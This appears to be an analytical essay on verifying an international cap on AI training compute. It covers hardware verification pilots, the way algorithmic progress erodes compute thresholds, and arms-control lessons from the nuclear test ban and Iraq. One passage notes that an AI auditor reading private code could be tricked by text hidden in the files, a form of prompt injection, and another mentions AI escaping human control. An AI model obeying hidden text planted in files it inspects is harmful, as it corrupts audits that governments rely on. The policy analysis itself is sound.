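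The other pilot is at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with 16 H100 chips between them, which will go on doing ordinary work during the tests. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will try to defeat the system using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will come out even if they are bad. The project should take 18 months. Among its targets are to:

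- estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%
- detect when somebody moves the chips without permission
- detect network traffic above an agreed limit
- fix every serious security flaw that the tests find.

At a site with 30,000 chips, a 10% error in power readings could hide the work of 3,000. Those chips would need more than two and a half years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but about ten days for one of 10^24. Power readings might therefore be good enough to enforce a high cap at one site, but a low cap would need the other evidence too.

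Lucid says its pilot is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and it can't reveal anything about chips outside it. The pilot has 16 H100s, too few to require monitoring under MIRI's draft agreement.

Neither company's description of its pilot includes results from a complete system. Lucid reports Amodo's assessment that the algorithms for recomputation have progressed well but almost everything needed to use them in a real data centre has not. Amodo rates the security of the recomputation servers, the installation of taps and the physical audits as "not on track". When Lucid wrote, nobody had started testing a recomputation system by attacking it.

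Even a working system might leave too much room for cheating. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, developers could probably work around the current prototypes and keep training, though stricter checks could probably delay them by at least a year. A year would be valuable in an emergency, but it's much less than the lasting ban MIRI wants.

The field is still tiny but is attracting people from related areas. A workshop in May drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

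### Why a threshold goes out of date

A cap on training compute would restrain AI less each year, even if both countries kept to it, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, a model that takes 97 days to train on 30,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on 10,000 chips next year and about 370 in four years. At 2025 prices, the cost of the chips would fall from nearly $1 billion to about $12 million over those four years.

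Sometimes progress comes all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Inspectors might not learn of the next such idea until somebody had used it.

DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials when it was released in January 2025, and DeepSeek gave some of the credit to better algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses R1 as an example of why chips and data centres are unreliable signs of how advanced a country's AI is. Training R1 took about a twenty-fifth of the calculations that a cap of 10^26 would allow, so inspectors enforcing that cap would have had no violation to report.

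A threshold can also miss what happens after the main training run. Developers often improve a finished model with further training, which is why MIRI's draft has a separate, lower limit for that. They can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it, which OpenAI made prominent with its "o-series". A limit on training doesn't count that computing, and Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover it.

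Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Each reduction would make verification harder, because inspectors would have to watch smaller groups of chips and account for more of the computing at each site. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers could eventually become dangerous, but they don't think anyone should monitor them.

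Baker and colleagues add that proving a country stayed below a threshold is different from proving that its AI is safe. To prove safety, inspectors would have to test the models, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

### A ban on certain research

Scher and colleagues would deal with better algorithms by banning the research that produces them. The ban would cover work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

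A limit on AI research is the hardest of the four to verify with equipment, because developing a new idea may take few chips or none. Inspectors would have to find out what people are working on. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could start interviewing them, running whistleblower programmes and gathering intelligence without new technology.

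Inspectors could also look for the results of banned research. Under the draft, medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before each run. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done banned research. The code might contain trade secrets, so software could perhaps read it instead of inspectors. In Agentic Witnessing, a system that Cankaya describes, an AI auditor reads private files and replies only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Somebody could still try to trick the auditor with text hidden in the files, and no auditor can read code that a country hasn't declared.

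Whistleblowers might be the best source on a secret project, but they may be harder to find in China. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but a Chinese engineer who relied on those protections would be taking an enormous risk, as would an American who revealed a secret military project to Chinese inspectors.

The rule itself would be hard to write. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to train a medical model may also have found a cheaper way to train a general one. If the two governments disagreed about whether that was allowed, even honest answers in an interview wouldn't settle whether anyone had broken the agreement.

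Verification through people also works less well as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project would need fewer researchers, so fewer people could report it or give inconsistent answers in an interview. Inspectors would instead have to monitor the chips running the AI that does the research, using the taps and recomputation that Amodo and Lucid are still trying to get working on a few servers.

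## How much verification is enough, and whether demanding it causes delay

Even if the pilots at Amodo and Lucid go well and inspectors can soon tell what 30,000 chips were calculating last month, the United States and China might still fail to agree. Governments already have a good system for detecting nuclear tests, with about 300 sensor stations around the world. Baker found no known case in which it had missed a major violation. But the treaty banning all nuclear tests, finished in 1996, can't take effect until 44 particular countries ratify it, and eight of them had not when Baker wrote in 2023.

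### What else the inspectors would see

Two rivals in an arms race could usually save a lot of money by agreeing to stop, but they rarely do. The standard explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this incomplete, because a government can prove its compliance by letting the other side monitor it. They argue that the main obstacle is what else the other side would learn from monitoring.

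In their model, one country could secretly build new weapons and the other monitors it. A deal between them has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that it isn't worth trying.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather attack, or resume the arms race with its new knowledge, than keep the deal.

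The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of access, and the security requirement sets a maximum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would be tempted to cheat unless the US had at least a 70% chance of catching it. Satellites and spies give the US a 40% chance, network taps would raise it to 75%, and inspectors free to read any code would raise it to 95%. A deal is possible if China can tolerate what the taps would reveal. Otherwise there is no deal, even though both countries might have preferred one.

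The minimum depends on how quickly cheating would work. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, a country complies when

[s + t(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × A − k

Here s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a year, and t is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that hasn't succeeded. R is the reward for complying, which a cheater loses if caught or once its new weapons become visible. A is how much better off a cheater would be with the weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is what the effort costs.

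If R is 5, A is 20, k is 1 and s is 20%, monitoring has to catch at least half of all unsuccessful attempts. If s rises to 25%, it has to catch 73%. If better algorithms raised s by letting a country train a dangerous model sooner, inspectors would need more access than before, even though the agreement had not changed.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam himself, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme. To rule that out, inspectors would have had to learn how his bodyguards worked, while the US was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's obstruction as evidence that he still had the weapons, and the US invaded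 in 2003.

China could have a similar worry about AI. A complete list of its data centres would help inspectors look for forbidden training, but an adversary could also use it to choose targets. A Chinese official who had heard Hausenloy or Harris discuss disrupting China's AI might reasonably want to keep some locations secret, even if every chip there was doing permitted work.

Inspections can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because its stocks had run low, a shortage the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties, by contrast, needed no inspectors, because spies could see a battleship under construction. In an AI agreement, China has more reason than the US to fear exposing weakness, because it has fewer chips and may not want Washington to know exactly how few.

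One of Coe and Vaynman's results seems encouraging for AI. They calculate that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the US would learn of Chinese cheating at once and could respond at least as well as if it had never signed.

But they assume that arming is purely a cost, whereas training AI also produces something people will pay for. They mention a similar problem from the 1920s, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Such a ban would have been fairly easy to check, but governments would have given up too much. A low cap on all AI training would also be fairly easy to check, because inspectors wouldn't need to find out what a model is for, but countries would again give up too much.

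### Civilian and military uses that look alike

An agreement that limited only military AI would avoid most of that economic cost, but it would be much harder to check. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they will see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

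| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with few inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies. They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress that they could reveal too much about American satellites.

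Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". That word is probably too strong for the limits discussed here. Their 24 cases don't include AI, because they left out technologies that only support or improve weapons. They are also thinking of rules that separate military from civilian AI, whereas a cap on training compute would cover both.

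A technology can also move out of the dead zone or one of the other difficult categories. In 1964 the US proposed a freeze on missiles and asked to inspect Soviet space-launch sites, because missiles and space rockets looked similar. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their missiles in underground silos and had developed larger rockets for space, so Washington could tell the two apart and stopped asking for inspections. Negotiators could try to create a similar difference deliberately for AI by requiring companies to train models and serve users in separate buildings.

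For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what countries do rather than what they own. A rule against AI attacks on power grids, for example, would not require inspecting any models. They acknowledge that nobody could respond until the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for an AI that has escaped human control.

### Three inspections or seven

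Even if two governments agree on what inspectors may see, each still has to decide how much confidence is enough. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher studies this question in the test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. She concludes that American assumptions about verification shaped the debate at home in ways that made lasting agreement harder. As Daley summarises her argument, instruments narrow the range of reasonable opinion, but politicians choose how much of the remaining risk to accept.

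The best-known example is the 1963 dispute over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, in 1960 the US suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviets offered three. The Soviets later withdrew their offer for a while, but by February 1963 they said they might accept two or three, and the Americans were asking for seven.

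The US had once insisted that any number must rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities", according to an Eisenhower Library document published by ICAAD. Better seismology justified part of the reduction from 20, but officials who knew the same science still disagreed on the number. At a White House meeting that month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said there would be about 60 suspicious events a year and that "6 or 8 to 10" visits would be enough to deter a significant test, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*. William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, thought six acceptable when official policy was still ten. President Kennedy would consider five, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003).

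A rough calculation shows why the science couldn't settle it. Suppose intelligence reduces the list to 30 suspicious events a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and they always recognise the site of a nuclear test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 7 | 23% | 83% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but neither number would reliably catch a single test. Whether seven is enough depends on how much a country could gain from one test or from six, and how much it would mind getting caught. Foster's staff thought the Soviets might get away with one small test, or a few, but not with a useful series, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*. John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought careful planning could hide even a useful series. McNamara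 accepted that a treaty carried some risk, but thought having no treaty was riskier.

Closing the gap of four inspections would not have been enough for a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about arrangements for the visits and about how many automatic seismic stations to put on Soviet territory. The US wanted ten stations and the Soviets offered three. They also disagreed about what the US had offered. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed numbers with a Soviet minister without an interpreter, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviets thought Dean had offered two to four visits, and Dean was sure the figure had been eight to ten.

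Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also disliked the idea of foreign inspectors. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. In July 1963 he withdrew his offer of inspections. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union then banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, a ban that needed no inspectors.

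For a cap on AI training, negotiators would similarly have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. Tests like Lucid's could show that a system catches 90% of forbidden runs, but negotiators would still have to judge whether 90% is enough.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's article from August 2026 combines Coe and Vaynman's trade-off with Gallagher's account of politics. He argues that in AI each problem makes the other worse, in a loop:

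1. A country fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it limits what they can see.
2. With less access, the other side is less certain that the country is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring.
5. The inspected country becomes more worried about its secrets, and the loop starts again.

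Genuine technical doubts can drive the third step. In the test ban talks, opponents pointed out that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but they tended to assume that the cavity would be easy to dig and keep secret, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be. Someone who opposes an AI agreement can similarly treat every imaginable way to cheat, such as spreading a training run over many small sites, as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

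AI could speed up the loop because the software that finds a forbidden training run can also find secrets. Suppose a data centre reports only the total number of calculations it does each day. Over a year, those totals might show how often a lab starts new experiments, and gaps might show how often its chips break down. The other government could combine them with satellite photographs and job advertisements to learn more. It could also keep the data until it has better AI to analyse it. Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder, because a country has to worry about what a future system might infer from today's reports.

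Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Before anyone installs a monitoring system, engineers would measure what it reveals besides compliance, including when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. The inspected country could then check what the system had collected and kept. Researchers have done something like this for six narrow verification tasks, but not for a whole system that a hostile government is trying to exploit. Filterability also can't restrict what spies learn elsewhere.

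He also wants independent experts to test claims about cheating, using methods and assumptions that both sides accept beforehand. If someone says that a run could be hidden across 20 sites, the experts would try to hide one. They could then publish how likely the method is to work without explaining how to do it. If both governments trust the experts, this would make it harder to keep inventing new doubts just before an agreement.

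He would also start joint tests before the two governments commit to positions. An international group of seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which unofficial groups could begin.

Daley says these measures would slow the loop but not break it. No one has observed the loop in AI, because there is no agreement yet, and it doesn't have to run in the direction he fears. In 1987 the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories led Washington to reduce its demands, and a treaty followed. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Both governments had reconsidered which secrets mattered, and Washington and Beijing could do the same for their data centres.

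### When penalties can replace detection

A government can also make up for imperfect detection with heavier penalties. Under the earlier formula, a state expects to lose by cheating if its chance of getting caught is above G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss if caught. If G is 3, raising L from 1 to 9 lowers that threshold from 75% to 25%.

Only timely detection counts. If inspectors catch 80% of forbidden training runs, but catch half of those only after the model is finished and copied, the useful detection rate is 40%. That rate would be enough with the heavy penalty but far too low with the light one.

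The same formula explains why two honest officials can agree on everything about the sensors and still disagree about whether verification is adequate. One who thinks a secret run would give China a modest advantage might put G at 3. Another who thinks it might give China lasting superiority might put G at 30. Even with a penalty of 9, the second official would want a 77% chance of timely detection. Deterrence, however, depends on China's own estimates of G and L, which Washington can only guess.

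Heavy penalties deter only if the other side believes they will be imposed, and Russia faced few consequences for years after the US discovered its banned missile. They also make false alarms more dangerous, because an honest country could be punished for a faulty chip or a software error.

For the most powerful AI, G and L may not be independent. A country that built superintelligence might ignore sanctions or defend itself against retaliation, so the penalty would disappear when the US most needed it. Penalties can therefore replace some detection in an agreement about moderately dangerous systems, but an agreement about superintelligence would depend almost entirely on catching the training run before it finishes.

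### What it costs to wait

If the tools for strong verification will take years to build, governments could wait for them or sign a weaker agreement first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 4% without an agreement, 2.5% with a weak one and 1% with a strong one. The strong one becomes possible after three years. Adding up the yearly risks over six years gives:

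| | First three years | Next three years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait for the strong agreement** | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| **Keep the weak agreement permanently** | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| **Start weak, then strengthen** | 7.5% | 3% | 10.5% |

(Compounding the risks lowers each total slightly, to about 14%, 14% and 10%.)

Starting with a weak agreement and then strengthening it is clearly the best of the three options, if it is possible. But a weak agreement may remove the pressure for a strong one. Over ten years, the total risk is 19% with waiting and 25% with a permanent weak agreement. Signing the weak agreement is therefore better than waiting only if the government has at least a 57% chance of getting the strong one on schedule.

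That assumes waiting is certain to produce the strong agreement, which favors the case for waiting. If waiting has an 80% chance of producing it, the weak agreement needs only a 17% chance of being followed by the strong one to be the better choice. If waiting has less than about a 71% chance, the weak agreement is better even if nobody ever strengthens it. So someone who wants to wait has to show both that a weak agreement would hinder a strong one and that waiting would probably produce one.

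Hawks would question the 2.5%. If China cheated on a weak agreement while the US complied, the yearly risk might be 5%, higher than with no agreement. Starting with a weak agreement would then carry a total risk of 18% over six years, compared with 15% for waiting. This is a good argument against an unverified cap on American training, but not against a hotline.

The test ban gives some support to both sides. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 while they were still negotiating an inspection system. The pause lasted nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), and ended when Moscow resumed testing. So an unverified agreement did hold for a while, but it did not lead to a stronger one, and after it collapsed the US and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

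In 1963 the American and British negotiators accepted the partial test ban "as a first step towards the comprehensive agreement", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The ban ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, whose radioactive fallout had alarmed people around the world. But Burr and Montford point out that it also made underground tests routine, which helped the superpowers develop new weapons. Once the fallout stopped, the public had much less reason to demand a complete ban, and six decades later a comprehensive treaty has still not entered into force.

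Kennedy still had good reason not to hold out for a complete ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed one and Khrushchev had just ruled out inspections, so waiting would probably have produced more fallout and no better treaty. Governments can spend years on verification without getting a stricter limit, as they did with the Threshold Test Ban, which waited sixteen years for ratification.

### Building an incomplete system early

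Baker's 2023 study recommends deliberately starting with an incomplete verification system for AI. The system would include the legal powers and inspection methods that governments would need to close its gaps quickly if they became more worried. Companies and officials could get used to inspections while little was at stake, and learn whether their secrets were safe.

International nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. But for decades they concentrated on the sites governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system only after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

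This history is less comforting for AI than Baker suggests. There was time to strengthen the weak nuclear verification system because every secret programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. An early AI verification system would probably also start with declared data centres, because those are the easiest to inspect. If it missed a hidden one, there might not be time to fix the system.

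Baker's pattern of weak verification systems growing into strong ones is also based on systems that became strong. Estimating how often weak systems grow stronger would require counting those that never did, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had no standing inspection system for more than fifty years.

China might object to inspections that come before any limits. Moscow did in the early Cold War, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. American officials saw promises to disarm without controls as empty gestures, while the Soviets saw inspections without disarmament as espionage. SIPRI saw little reason to doubt either side's sincerity. An early AI verification system would therefore need to give China something in return, such as equal access to American data centres or a modest limit on both countries.

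The proposal still makes sense for steps that would do little harm if they failed. For example, the two countries could test network taps in a jointly run data centre, or each declare a few large sites. The proposal makes less sense as a reason to accept a binding cap that nobody can check yet. Negotiators could make the first agreement expire after three years unless both governments strengthened it, which would keep pressure on them to do so. But the governments might miss the deadline and be left with no agreement.

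### Telling a sincere demand from a pretext

Some people who call for better verification want an agreement they can rely on, and others want no agreement. Asking what they would do if verification were perfect can help tell them apart. At a meeting in April 1963, Maxwell Taylor said on behalf of the Joint Chiefs that a complete test ban was against the national interest, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. He also complained about inadequate safeguards. The Chiefs may well have meant the complaint, but fixing the safeguards wouldn't have won them over, because they believed that America needed to keep testing. Better verification likewise wouldn't win over a hawk who wants to preserve the American lead in AI.

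Officials may not answer that question honestly, so it helps to look at what they do:

- **Whether they say what would satisfy them.** A sincere critic can usually name a standard, such as a 90% chance of detecting a large run within a month. It's a bad sign if the standard rises each time engineers meet it, as it did when the first Bush administration added an unspecified waiting period before any new limits on nuclear tests.
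- **Whether the demand fits the agreement.** Somebody who insists on finding every hidden chip before accepting a cap on training has a point. Somebody who insists on it before accepting a hotline probably doesn't want the hotline.
- **Whether they would accept the same inspections at home.** The Reagan administration, once Moscow agreed, would not.
- **Whether they support work on the tools.** It is hard to believe an official who says that AI can't be verified and also votes against research on verifying it.
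- **Whether they compare the risks of an agreement with the risks of having none.** McNamara did this in 1963. A critic who mentions only the ways an agreement could fail has left out half the decision.

None of these signs is conclusive. Critics may raise their standard because they have learned something, or because they are honestly mistaken. In 1959 the US told the Soviets that new data had made underground tests look harder to identify than experts had thought. This caused further delay, and the data turned out to be misleading. At least some of the Reagan officials who retreated from their own inspection demands had made them sincerely.

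Officials within a government also have different motives. In 2003 and 2004, the US State Department's verification and East Asia bureaus fought over who would write a paper on verifying North Korea's nuclear disarmament, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*. The verification bureau wanted to be able to find hidden facilities, while the East Asia bureau worried that strong demands would prevent any agreement. Both concerns were reasonable, and a North Korean diplomat could not have told from the final paper which bureau had won or why.

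The same caution applies when a country refuses inspectors. Washington thought it knew why Saddam was refusing them, and it was wrong. If China rejects a particular inspection, American negotiators could offer another that checks the same thing but reveals less, such as having a sealed computer examine code instead of a person. A government only protecting its secrets has a reason to consider the offer. If China rejects every version and proposes none of its own, the suspicion that it plans to cheat, or simply doesn't want a deal, becomes much stronger.
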